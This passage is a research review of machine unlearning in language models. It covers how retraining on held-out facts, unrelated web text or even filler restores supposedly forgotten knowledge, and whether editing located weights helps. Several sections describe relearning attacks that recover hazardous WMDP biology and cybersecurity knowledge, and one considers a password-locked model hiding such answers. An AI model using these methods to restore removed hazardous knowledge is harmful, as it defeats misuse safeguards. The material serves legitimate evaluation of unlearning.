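In one of their experiments, a small language model learned to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b instead, on strings that always contained one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding 1. The model seemed to lose the ability to count a. But when the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, they could restore that ability by pruning just 5 to 15 neurons that had been masking it.

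Jain and colleagues also brought abilities back by training in the reverse direction. In a more realistic version, they pretrained models on short children's stories, some with plot twists, and fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. They then trained the models to write twists again, alongside a control model whose pretraining had contained none. One fine-tuned model and the control both started with twists in 12 percent of their stories. The fine-tuned model reached 56 percent after 30 training steps and 69 percent after 300, while the control reached 31 and 44 percent. By 3,000 steps, the control had caught up. The fine-tuned model's early lead over a model never taught twists supports the view that the older ability had survived. The figures are rough, however. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each may come from as few as 16 stories.

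Unlearning is a short round of fine-tuning. If it only adds a wrapper that hides pretrained facts, training on T can remove the wrapper and bring the facts back. Birthdays that a model learned by fine-tuning may be stored only in the small changes that fine-tuning made, so unlearning could overwrite them. This would explain Deeb and Roger's results, but they did not test it.

A reader of Roger's essay proposed another explanation. Random birthdays are unrelated, so the model may store each in isolation, which could make them easier to remove and stop training on T from affecting V. Roger replied that exact years of historical events are fairly isolated too, yet they came back about as readily as the facts in MMLU and WMDP. The stress test is further evidence against the second part of the proposal, because training on some of the same kind of random birthdays brought back the others. Mixing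 random birthdays into the pretraining text would show whether the randomness or the fine-tuning matters more.

It is also unclear how general the difference is. Deeb and Roger did recover the unlearned facts with an earlier version of the birthday list, which contained a few names twice with different years, but the result reversed when they removed the duplicates. Guo and colleagues obtained high recovery on birthdays with Llama 3 8B Instruct. With plain gradient ascent, accuracy fell to 23.5 percent and rose to 87.2 after training on T, and with RMU it rose from 36.3 to 88.5. Their Llama runs of gradient difference and Random Incorrect Answer are inconclusive because accuracy was still above 60 percent after unlearning. On a second model, Zephyr 7B, those two methods cut accuracy from 96.1 percent to 32.5 and 35.7, and training on T raised it only to 46.5 and 47.5. That partial recovery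 is closer to Deeb and Roger's result for birthdays than to their result for pretrained facts.

A low score on fine-tuned facts may also reflect how the tester phrased the questions. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined models that matched a retrained reference on the phrasings used in unlearning. On new paraphrases, their loss on the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability, so the models still had the facts. Deeb and Roger's change of format partly guards against this, but a multiple-choice score is a less sensitive measure than a probability.

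These results are a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, which test unlearning on facts about invented authors that the model learned by fine-tuning. A method may score well on such a benchmark and still leave pretrained knowledge in place, and most of the knowledge that raises concerns about misuse comes from pretraining.

### When the facts stay away

Deeb and Roger express the developer's goal as

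$$U^* = \arg\min_U \ \max_{\text{Attack}} \ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\big].$$

The best unlearning method minimizes the average accuracy on V that the strongest possible attack can reach. Training on T is only one attack, so other attacks might succeed even if it fails.

Sometimes an attack fails only because the attacker chose poor settings. RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, adds noise to a model's internal activations on harmful text. After searching a wide range of learning rates and numbers of epochs, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a RepNoise model to the same accuracy that the original model reached with fine-tuning.

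A more basic weakness is that training on T can reveal V only if the same mechanism hides both. Deeb and Roger expected the test to miss facts that a method had hidden one by one in separate parts of a model. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built something close to this in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. They divided the WMDP questions into groups A, B and C, then trained the model first to unlearn A while keeping B and C, next to unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally to unlearn all three. They aimed to block A in a way that training on C would not undo.

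After ordinary RMU, training on C brought accuracy on A to 43 percent. With the layered version, it reached only 26 percent, about the level of guessing, and someone using only this test would have concluded that the information was gone. But when Qian and colleagues trained on raw text about C instead of quiz questions, accuracy on A rose to 36 percent. Some of that gain could come from the model learning facts about A from the text, because raw text is harder to keep free of them. The layered version also blocked recovery in only one direction, since training on A brought accuracy on C to 50 percent.

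Xiao and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why recovery is usually so easy. A model's activations vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which many facts share. Ordinary unlearning changes the activations mainly along these directions, and training on T quickly reverses the change. In a simplified model, the share of the change that training reverses along direction k is

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r},$$

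where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T_r$ the number of training steps and c a constant. By the time training has reversed 90 percent of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

They therefore removed the dominant directions when calculating the unlearning loss, so that unlearning would act on the minor ones. Combined with two earlier techniques, this left accuracy on Years at 25.9 percent after unlearning and 30.9 percent after training on T, compared with 68.4 percent for the original model. The model's MMLU score barely fell, from 65.1 to 63.8. So pretrained knowledge does not always return at the high rates found in 2024. But the formula describes how slowly training undoes a change, not whether the information is gone. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited training could not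 reliably reconstruct the minor directions. If so, this attack would fail, but others might still work.

Damage to the model can also keep recovery low. When Guo and colleagues used NPO to unlearn the MMLU facts, retraining raised accuracy only from 31.2 to 38.8 percent. The same model scored zero on both a reasoning test and a factual knowledge test. A model this damaged may be unable to use the facts it still holds.

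The discussion under Roger's essay includes a more worrying case, in which a developer trains a model to answer questions on a hazardous topic only when the prompt contains a password. If the model also resisted fine-tuning, an attacker without the password would learn nothing by training it on T, although all the information would still be in the weights. Roger thinks developers can't make a model this resistant to an attacker with full access and decent resources, and that the test depends on this being true.

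Another reader objected that the test might instead be too strict. Perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter could leave a gap that matches the missing material, and a little related training could then fill it. This is possible for a connected story, because some parts help in guessing others. For independent facts, a gap that let someone work out the missing answers would itself contain information about them, so it would not count as removal under Deeb and Roger's definition. Random Incorrect Answer could leave such a gap because it trains on every wrong option, which makes the right answer the only option it never presents as true.

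### Facts and skills

The test needs a T that teaches nothing about V, and skills don't divide in this way. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example. Retraining a model on half of a set of programming exercises will also make it better at the other half, whether or not any of the old ability survived. For the same reason, Deeb and Roger dropped WMDP questions that asked which inputs would make a piece of code return a given value.

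Roger suggests that developers could still remove many skills by removing the facts they depend on, such as Python's syntax. That might weaken a skill, but the skill still couldn't be tested this way, because a programming language's rules appear together in almost any program, so an attacker's examples would teach them again.

Claims that a region stores particular facts are much better suited to the test. Someone could hold at zero the sparse sets of weights that Bayazit and colleagues found in GPT-2 models, retrain the rest of the model on four-fifths of a collection of facts, and test it on the last fifth. If the facts are independent of one another, recall of that last fifth well above the never-taught baseline would mean that information about those facts had been outside the region all along.

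## Forgotten knowledge returns after training on unrelated data

Deeb and Roger retrained their models on facts from the same collections as the facts they tested, and in the same quiz format. Other researchers have restored removed knowledge with text that is less closely connected to it, or has no obvious connection. They call this benign relearning because the training data do not contain the removed content. Such text may not be entirely unrelated, though, because text on a different topic can share phrasing with the forgotten facts or depend on the same weights that the unlearning damaged.

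### From the same authors to ordinary web pages

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) first tested retraining on data closely related to the forgotten material. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten of the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset. Then they retrained it on questions and answers about those authors, leaving out every pair that mentioned a chosen book. Before unlearning, the model completed a list of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's books with "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, it wrote "Tensor Law". After retraining on pairs about another of his books, it wrote "Le Petit Sultan" again.

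In a similar experiment, Llama-2-7B recovered the name Hermione Granger after retraining on Harry Potter text that never mentioned her. In both experiments, more than 70 percent of attempts to recover a missing keyword succeeded after light unlearning. The success rate fell with longer unlearning and, on TOFU, also when retraining continued past about 40 steps.

For hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues used data less closely related to the unlearned text. They unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity text from Zephyr 7B, then trained the model on paragraphs of general background that a GPT model had written from public articles. None of the paragraphs directly answered a test question. GPT-4 graded the model's free-form answers to 70 questions. The average grade fell from 5.92 to 1.67 after unlearning with gradient ascent and to 1 after unlearning with NPO. Training on the background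 paragraphs raised it to 5.2 and 5.08, respectively.

These grades are weak evidence about whether particular facts returned. They reflect how relevant an answer is to the question, and the unlearned model's answers could be garbled, so a model that had regained fluent English and picked up some background would also score higher. Ruling this out would require showing that a model never taught the facts still gets a low grade after training on the same paragraphs.

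Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, also retrained models on data that did not share a subject with the forgotten knowledge. They applied two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, to Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B Instruct, then fine-tuned the models on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions in percent.

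| Model and method | Original | After unlearning | After unlearning, answered questions only | After training on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 39.1 | 65.7 |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 59.4 | 72.7 |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 29.6 | 72.0 |

The recovery looks complete in every row, but what came back differs. Some scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing because the unlearned models often gave no valid answer. Zephyr after LLMU answered only about a quarter of the questions, but got 68.9 percent of those right. Unless it answered only the easy ones, it had kept the facts and mostly stopped answering. Llama after RMU is stronger evidence that knowledge returned, because its answers were barely better than guesses before it was trained on web pages, and it scored 72 percent afterward.

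Some of those web pages may have been about biology. But Doshi and Stickland trained for only 1,000 steps and found that 100 were usually enough for a full recovery, which is very little time to learn a specialized subject. Fresh learning is an even less plausible explanation for a result in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). Łucki and colleagues restored most of the hazardous knowledge in an RMU model with ten unrelated examples, which are too few to contain the answers to hundreds of biology questions.

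### What the data share with the forgotten facts

Hu and colleagues expected recovery to depend on how closely the training data correlate with the forgotten content. BLUR, a later benchmark from the same group, seemed to confirm this, since training on text closer in topic restored more of that content. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two problems with that comparison. The sets of on-topic text were larger, so one pass through them gave the model more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a single measurement can miss the peak.

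When Yoon and colleagues trained on each dataset for the same number of steps and took the best score from each run, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, training on "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, restored about as much performance as training on passages about Harry Potter. The score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with the original model's answers, so part of the gain may reflect recovered phrasing rather than recovered facts.

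They then used TOFU to separate topic from phrasing. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a place and date of birth. One retraining set asked other things about the same authors. The other asked for the full names of different authors in almost the same words. They measured the similarity of two strings as

$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

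where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one string into the other and $|s|$ is a string's length. The set with similar phrasing averaged 0.45 against the target questions, and the set about the same authors averaged 0.23. For comparison, the filler text scored 0.18 against the Harry Potter questions, so 0.23 is not far above the level of text with no connection at all.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the target authors restored no names, however long it lasted. Training on similarly phrased questions about other authors restored names within a few updates. The first set failed even though it contained the missing names many times, in questions such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Yoon and colleagues also used both sets to train a model that had never learned about the target authors. It produced none of the names in 47 steps, so the names that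 came back in the unlearned model must have survived in its weights.

They argue that unlearning mostly suppressed the stock phrase that opens each answer ("The full name of the author is ..."). The loss on that phrase rose much more than on the name itself. Retraining on other authors restored the phrase, and the name came back with it. To test this, they paraphrased the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. Unlearning then suppressed the phrase and the name about equally, and after 50 steps of it, retraining brought back no names.

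"Sentence structure" may be too narrow a description of what the two sets of name questions share, because they also ask for the same kind of fact. The retraining questions also came from the retain set, so the original model already knew the answers. Ordinary unlearning had badly damaged that knowledge, with a ROUGE score of 0.10 on retained authors, compared with 0.41 when the forget set was paraphrased. Retraining on retained names may therefore have repaired a general ability to name authors. Retraining on similarly worded questions whose answers the original model had never learned would help separate the effect of wording from that of rehearsal.

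Phrasing explains less outside TOFU. On the Harry Potter questions, similarity to the target was 0.19 for the passages about Harry Potter and 0.18 for both the general text about magic and the filler, a difference too small to explain much.

Unlearning two subjects together can link them. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) unlearned biology and cybersecurity together, using a variant of RMU that adds a fixed random direction to the model's activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on five cybersecurity samples from the forget set then raised accuracy on the biology questions from 26.8 to 58.1 percent, close to the original 63.9. The five samples teach no biology, so undoing the disturbance for cybersecurity apparently undid much of it for biology too.

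The same researchers also found that fine-tuning these models on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, did not bring back the forgotten knowledge. This seems to contradict Łucki and colleagues, whose tests they were following. The way retraining changes damaged weights may help explain why general text could work in one case and fail in another.

### Retraining pulls weights back

Researchers using small neural networks to model human memory saw this effect in the 1980s. In 1986, Hinton and Sejnowski trained a network to connect written words with meanings, damaged it, and retrained it on some of the words. Its performance on the other words improved too. Hinton and Plaut showed in 1987 that when new learning has blurred old associations, retraining the network on some of them can restore the rest.

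This happens because each weight serves many items, and the original values suit all of them. Damage moves the weights away from those values. Retraining on some items moves the weights part of the way back, which also helps the items left out.

A network with three weights is enough to show it. The output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight.

| Item | Inputs | Correct output |
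|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0 | 3 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 4 |
| C | 1, 0, 1 | 5 |

The weights (2, 1, 3) get all three items right. Now lower every weight by 1. The outputs fall to 1, 2 and 3, so each is too low by 2. Retrain on A and B alone with the usual rule,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} (w \cdot x_i - t_i)\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is an item's input, $t_i$ its correct output and η the step size. With η = 0.1, the output for C rises from 3 to 4.11 in five steps and eventually settles at 4.33. C has regained two-thirds of its loss without appearing in the training data. A network that starts with all its weights at zero and learns only A and B gives 2.33 for C, so A and B could not have supplied the whole answer.

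Retraining on A and B does not restore C if the damage leaves A and B correct. For example, changing the original weights by (−1, +1, −1), to (1, 2, 2), also lowers C from 5 to 3. This change is exactly as large as the first, but A and B stay correct. Retraining on them changes nothing because there are no errors to correct, so C stays at 3.

Xiao and colleagues' formula for language models follows the same pattern, in which training undoes damage fastest along the directions that most affect the outputs on the retraining items. The first kind of damage lay partly along such a direction, and training removed 30 percent of that part at every step. The second kind lay entirely along a direction with no effect on A or B.

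In these examples the retraining items belong to the set that the network originally learned. Harvey and Stone went further in 1996, in *Unicycling Helps Your French*. They showed that training on a new, unrelated set of associations usually improves imperfect recall of an old set. A short calculation makes this less mysterious. Let δ be the damage to the weights, $x$ the input of a new item, and $e_0$ the error that the undamaged network would have made on it. The damaged network's error is $e_0 + \delta \cdot x$, and one small training step changes the squared distance to the original weights by about

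$$-2\eta\,(e_0 + \delta \cdot x)(\delta \cdot x).$$

If $e_0$ is as likely to be positive as negative, its contribution averages to zero and leaves $-2\eta(\delta \cdot x)^2$, which is never positive. On average, then, the first steps move the weights back towards their old values. Later steps may move them away again, because fitting the new item also means correcting $e_0$, the error that the original weights made on it. This could be why recovery often peaked and then declined in the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Yoon and colleagues.

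The calculation also suggests that text the original model predicted well and the unlearned model predicts worse should work best. Nearly all of the error on such text comes from the damage, so correcting that error mostly undoes the damage. OpenWebText fits this description. In Doshi and Stickland's experiments, every unlearned model predicted it worse than before, slightly worse after RMU and often far worse after LLMU.

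Wikitext was different for Dang and colleagues because it was their retain set. Their unlearning method kept the model's activations on Wikitext close to their original values, so further training on other Wikitext articles may have repaired little, as with A and B after the second kind of damage. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it can't be complete, because RMU as Li and colleagues designed it protects Wikitext in the same way, and Łucki and colleagues still recovered knowledge from an RMU model by training it on unrelated text.

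The lack of recovery did not mean that the knowledge was gone. When Dang and colleagues cancelled the direction along which unlearning had shifted the activations, biology accuracy in the same model rose to 62.8 percent.

### Shared weights and a region held at zero

The pull depends on items sharing weights. If A, B and C each had its own weight, training on A and B could not help C. So when unrelated data restore a fact that they could not have taught, the fact and the data probably depend on some of the same weights. Researchers call this distributed storage, although the shared weights may only carry information to the output, as they did for Ada's and Ben's locker numbers.

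This kind of recovery doesn't show that the information was stored outside the weights that the unlearning changed. In the three-weight network, the damage changed every weight, so C couldn't have been stored anywhere else. The damage shifted the weights without erasing them, so they still carried information about C, and retraining shifted them back.

The result is different if researchers hold the region at zero. Setting the third of the original weights (2, 1, 3) to zero leaves A correct but lowers B to 1 and C to 2. If the third weight can change again, training on A and B ends at (1, 2, 2) and raises C to 3. If it has to stay at zero, training can correct B only by raising the second weight to 4, and A then requires the first to be −1. This lowers C from 2 to −1.

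If the region is held at zero, retraining cannot restore the original solution. It has to compensate by moving the other weights, which were never damaged, away from their original values, and this may hurt the items left out of retraining. The older theory therefore gives no reason to expect spontaneous recovery. If an arbitrary fact still came back, it would have to be stored outside the region. The unlearning experiments described here did not test this, because they let retraining change the weights that unlearning had altered.

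### A never-taught model can recover too

In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, the baseline model, which was never taught the knowledge, stayed at zero. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reported a similarly stable baseline for image classifiers. Training on the retain set alone raised accuracy on the forgotten pictures from around 50 percent to nearly 100, while a model retrained from scratch without those pictures stayed at around 50. Stable baselines make recovery easy to interpret.

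Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, found a case in which the baseline changes. They studied knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts of the form "Lyon, is in, France". An embedding model represents each entity and relation as a list of numbers, from which it calculates how plausible a fact is. Fazel and colleagues deleted a tenth of the facts in a graph of 14,541 entities, then continued training on a mix of old and new facts that included none of the deleted ones. They gave the same training to a reference model that had never seen the deleted facts.

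To measure recall, they hid one entity in each deleted fact and had the model rank all the candidates for the gap. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model that always ranked it fourth would score 0.25. In one run with GraphDPO, an existing unlearning method for knowledge graphs, the score rose by 0.0875, from 0.2292, while the reference model's score rose by 0.0381, from 0.2240.

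So about 44 percent of the apparent recovery also occurred in a model that had nothing to recover. Facts in a graph help predict one another. Someone's birthplace, for example, is a good clue to their nationality. Training on the remaining facts improved the reference model's guesses about the missing ones, which closed about two-thirds of the gap between it and the original model. Without a reference model for comparison, someone who saw an unlearned model close as much of the gap could easily mistake its inferences for recovered facts.

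Fazel and colleagues therefore count only the excess, which they call leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = \text{rise in the unlearned model} - \text{rise in the reference model}.$$

In the run above, the excess over the reference is 0.0494, so more than half of the rise needs another explanation. The reference is a little uncertain. Across retrainings with different random seeds, its average rise under another set of runs varied between 0.034 and 0.042, and GraphDPO's leakage varied between 0.037 and 0.045. An excess of less than 0.01 would have meant little, but this one is several times larger.

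Leakage also persisted when they trained only on facts new to both models. GraphDPO kept 68 percent of its usual leakage, about what one would expect from Harvey and Stone's result.

Almost nothing else a model knows helps it predict the names of invented authors, while facts in a knowledge graph are much easier to predict from other facts. WMDP questions are probably somewhere in between, since a model that knows general biology can work out some answers. A baseline is therefore especially important when the training uses Hu and colleagues' on-topic paragraphs, and less important when it uses ten unrelated examples. Deeb and Roger deal with this problem in their test of held-out facts by using facts that don't predict each other. Even a baseline of zero depends on the measure. Yoon and colleagues counted an answer only if it contained the author's exact full name, so they would have missed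 a small rise in the probability of the right name.

### Which changes last

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that models tended to recover less during relearning if unlearning had moved their weights further from the original. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of damage to the three-weight network were equally large and only one was reversible.

Fazel and colleagues tested both distance and direction. Their theory uses a tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step on one fact changes the score of another. In a simplified linear model, the share of an unlearning edit that survives further training along direction $k$ is

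$$\frac{\sigma}{\lambda_k + \sigma},$$

where $\lambda_k$ measures how strongly the direction affects the outputs on the retraining data and σ gets smaller as training gets longer. An edit lasts if it lies in directions that later training has little reason to correct. Their own method searches for such edits by predicting how later training will respond.

They compared several methods at a similar depth of forgetting. Plain unlearning had a leakage of 0.0250. Rewarding distance from the original weights reduced it to 0.0171, and their method reduced it to 0.0111. Adding random noise to the weights before retraining on the retained facts raised it to 0.0306, so moving the weights in arbitrary directions did not help.

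Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also use a kernel, to explain why further training reverses behaviour that a language model learned in fine-tuning. They divide the effect of each training step into a pull from the new data and a rebound that depends on the model's current behaviour. In the simplest case, the rebound at one position in an answer is

$$-p_+ \sum_i a_i^2 + p_- \sum_i b_i^2.$$

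Here $p_+$ is the probability that the model will show the trained behaviour, and $p_-$ is the probability that it won't. The $a_i$ are the probabilities of each possible next word when it does, and the $b_i$ are the corresponding probabilities when it doesn't. Suppose the behaviour is almost certain. If it always begins with the same word, the first sum is 1 and the rebound is strong. If it begins with any of ten words equally often, the first sum is 0.1 and the rebound is a tenth as strong.

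Narrow, repetitive training should therefore be easier to reverse, and Huang and colleagues saw this pattern when they varied the diversity of safety training data. Unlearning on questions with nearly identical wording is similarly narrow, which may help explain why paraphrasing the forget set made Yoon and colleagues' unlearning last. This link is tentative because Huang and colleagues tested safety behaviour, sentiment and a broader kind of misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, and because their theory assumes that the kernel's relative structure stays roughly stable during training.

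## Whether it matters which weights are edited

Many unlearning methods first locate the knowledge they are meant to remove, then change only the weights in that region. This should remove the knowledge more thoroughly and do less damage elsewhere. Hase and colleagues cast doubt on an earlier form of this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They studied model editing, which replaces one fact in a model with another, and causal tracing, a common way of choosing where to edit. An edit's success did not depend on whether it targeted the parts that causal tracing identified.

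The results of two later experiments seem to conflict on whether the same doubt applies to unlearning, but the experiments varied location in different ways and only one measured relearning. In that experiment, reported in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of region made a large difference to how much a model relearned. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) wrote facts into weights they had chosen and found no reliable advantage in unlearning the facts there.

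### Looking a fact up and writing it out

A model seems to answer a question about an athlete's sport in two stages. In the first, which Guo, Syed and colleagues call fact lookup, early feed-forward layers add information about the sport to the model's internal representation of the athlete's name. In the second, which they call attribute extraction, later attention heads and feed-forward layers extract that information and turn it into an answer.

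They compared two ways of finding which parts of the model to edit. The first, output tracing, measures how much each part affects the answer. Causal tracing, for example, corrupts the question, restores one part's original activation and measures how much this helps the model recover the right answer. Attribution patching is a faster approximation. Causal tracing and attribution patching both tend to pick out the extraction stage, because its parts act most directly on the answer.

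Guo, Syed and colleagues instead used intermediate activations to find the lookup stage. Using facts about 1,567 athletes in three sports, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the activations after a given layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers treated the feed-forward layers in each model's range as its lookup region.

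Probes of this kind need a small set of possible answers, so they didn't suit CounterFact, a collection of more varied facts. For CounterFact, the researchers first found the parts of the model that affect the answer directly, then the feed-forward layers that affect it through those parts.

The two kinds of region overlap. For one set of 16 CounterFact facts, the region from causal tracing included 36 percent of the lookup weights and 30 percent of the extraction weights. The contrast was clearer for attribution patching, whose region included 9 percent of the lookup weights and about 60 percent of the extraction weights.

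In one test, Guo, Syed and colleagues made models unlearn the sport of every basketball player by training only the chosen region. The table gives percent accuracy on the phrasing used in the unlearning (first column) and on four-option multiple-choice questions about the same facts (second column).

| Region that training could change | Original phrasing | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
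| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

After edits to the weights chosen by attribution patching, the models never gave the right answer in the original phrasing but still chose it 77 percent of the time in a multiple-choice quiz. The edits had blocked one way of reaching the answer but not another. Editing the lookup layers blocked both, but so did training the whole model without first locating the facts, which lowered its MMLU score by less than two points. The quiz is a lenient test of removal because every athlete the models were meant to forget played basketball, so a model could score below the 25 percent expected from guessing just by avoiding that answer.

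### Relearning half of the athletes

For the relearning test, Guo, Syed and colleagues chose 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to give a wrong sport for each. Following Deeb and Roger's design, they then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. They retrained with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to a model's existing weights, and applied it throughout the model so that the retraining could repair any part the edit had damaged.

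Retraining recovered as much as 63 percent of the forgotten information about the other half when causal tracing was used to choose the edited region, but about 20 percent when the edit was in the lookup layers. Those figures come from the 2024 version. In the abstract of the conference version, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) still report that edits to the lookup mechanism resist relearning, but they give no figures there.

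If the 20 percent is read as accuracy, it is below the roughly 33 percent expected from guessing among three sports. This suggests that the model was still giving some of the false answers it had learned. The test may therefore have measured both how well the model retained the false answer and how much of the old fact survived. The false answer also gives a clue to the true one, because it rules out one of the three sports.

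The probes are a useful second check because they don't depend on retraining. Guo, Syed and colleagues trained them on athletes whose sports they hadn't changed, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits guided by output tracing, probes on the early layers still identified the true sport almost perfectly. After edits to the lookup layers, they identified it much less often, and the false sport showed up early in the model instead. So the edits guided by output tracing had left the original information in place in earlier layers. Deeb and Roger's split-layer stress test created the same arrangement deliberately, storing facts in early layers and hiding them in later ones.

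The lookup region did best in the relearning test, but Guo, Syed and colleagues describe four baselines as competitive: training the whole model, all the feed-forward layers, a random selection of parts, or a random selection of feed-forward layers. The large gap is between output tracing and nearly everything else. This is good evidence that output tracing picks a poor place to edit, but only weak evidence that an editor has to find the right one.

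Guo, Syed and colleagues' other tasks can't settle whether it matters which weights are edited. When they changed the answer for every athlete in one sport, retraining on half of the athletes fully restored the original answer for the other half, whichever region they had edited. This is unsurprising, because the retraining examples all have the same answer as the test questions. On CounterFact, no method allowed more than 7 percent to return. They conclude that the retraining attack was too weak, though the result could also mean that every edit was thorough.

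### Facts written into a known tenth of the model

Nobody knows exactly where an ordinary model stores an athlete's sport, so a failed edit can always be blamed on poor localization. Lee and colleagues removed that excuse by deciding where the facts would go. They worked with value vectors, which are the rows of the second weight matrix in a feed-forward layer. For an input $x$, the layer's output is

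$$M(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a value vector and $m_i(x)$ measures how strongly the input activates it. On a common view of these models, the value vectors hold factual information and the activations select which of it to use.

The experiment used the invented authors in TOFU and had three steps.

1. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the retain set, 90 percent of the question-and-answer pairs, letting all its weights change. This model had never seen the forget set, so it was the ideal result of unlearning.
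2. They picked 10 percent of the value vectors at random from the whole model and trained only those on the forget set. Everything the model learned from the forget set was now in that tenth.
3. They made the model unlearn the forget set, changing either the same tenth or a different random tenth of the same size.

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct with four unlearning methods: a weighted form of gradient ascent, NPO, RMU, and DPO, which trains the model to prefer a version of "I don't know" to the original answer. Each comparison was repeated with five random choices of region.

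Lee and colleagues base their main measure on extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer someone has to supply before the model can complete the rest. If a model needs the first quarter, its extraction strength is 0.75. Good unlearning lowers this figure on the forget set and keeps it high on the retain set. More forgetting usually means more damage, so a single comparison could favour a method just because of where it stopped. To avoid this, they blended the weights from before and after unlearning in different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention for each blend, and took the area under the curve, which is larger when the trade-off is better.

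| Method | Llama, true location | Llama, other location | OLMo2, true location | OLMo2, other location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The true location did better in four of these eight comparisons. The average scores never differed by more than 0.007, while the choice of unlearning method could change the score by up to 0.2. The second measure was how closely the model resembled one that had never seen the forget set, when its general usefulness had fallen to 95 percent of its starting value. The true location did better in five of eight cases. Every p-value on both measures was above 0.3, so differences of this size would often arise by chance.

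High p-values don't prove that two things are equal, particularly with five runs each. The small differences matter more here, because they make a large advantage on the first measure unlikely. A replication with NPO on a collection of invented personal records gave 0.482 for the true location and 0.473 for the other.

Lee and colleagues then considered whether the unlearning methods explained this result. All four use a general training loss that sets no explicit targets for the value vectors, so they might fail to exploit the right location. The researchers therefore trained each region to make the output of every feed-forward layer match that of the model trained without the forget set. Training the wrong region reproduced those outputs about as well as training the right one.

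In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues tested three existing localization methods against random regions of the same size, and the random regions did better on both measures in both models. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of choosing which weights to update, using a dataset derived from TOFU. Random choice ranked third under both unlearning losses, ahead of choosing the weights that seemed to store the facts.

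Qian, Hong and colleagues also injected facts into Qwen2.5-7B, through either the model's own weights or an added LoRA module. Their detector identified the route almost perfectly, with a score of 0.981, where 0.5 is chance. But unlearning worked better in the LoRA module for 35 of the 36 facts, so editing where a fact was stored was the better choice for only 17. If half the facts were in each place, nearly all those in the model's own weights were easier to unlearn by editing the LoRA module. This may reflect how easily LoRA trains more than where facts are stored, but it is another case in which a developer who knows where a fact is stored still doesn't know where to edit.

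*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) cites contrary evidence. Many unlearning studies report that choosing which weights to edit based on a model's mechanisms works far better than choosing them at random. The paper's proposed explanation is that factual knowledge in feed-forward layers stays in place during further training, while skills that depend on attention tend to move. This can't explain Lee and colleagues' result, because the facts in that study were also in feed-forward layers.

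### What the wrong location leaves behind

Lee and colleagues show that unlearning can succeed without acting where the knowledge is stored, at least if success means that the model stops giving the answers and is otherwise undamaged. As in Deeb and Roger's stress test, a successful edit is not evidence that the edited weights stored the fact.

When Lee and colleagues edited the wrong tenth, the vectors that held the facts didn't change, so nothing had been removed by Deeb and Roger's definition. Editing the true location did change those vectors, although it may not have erased the facts.

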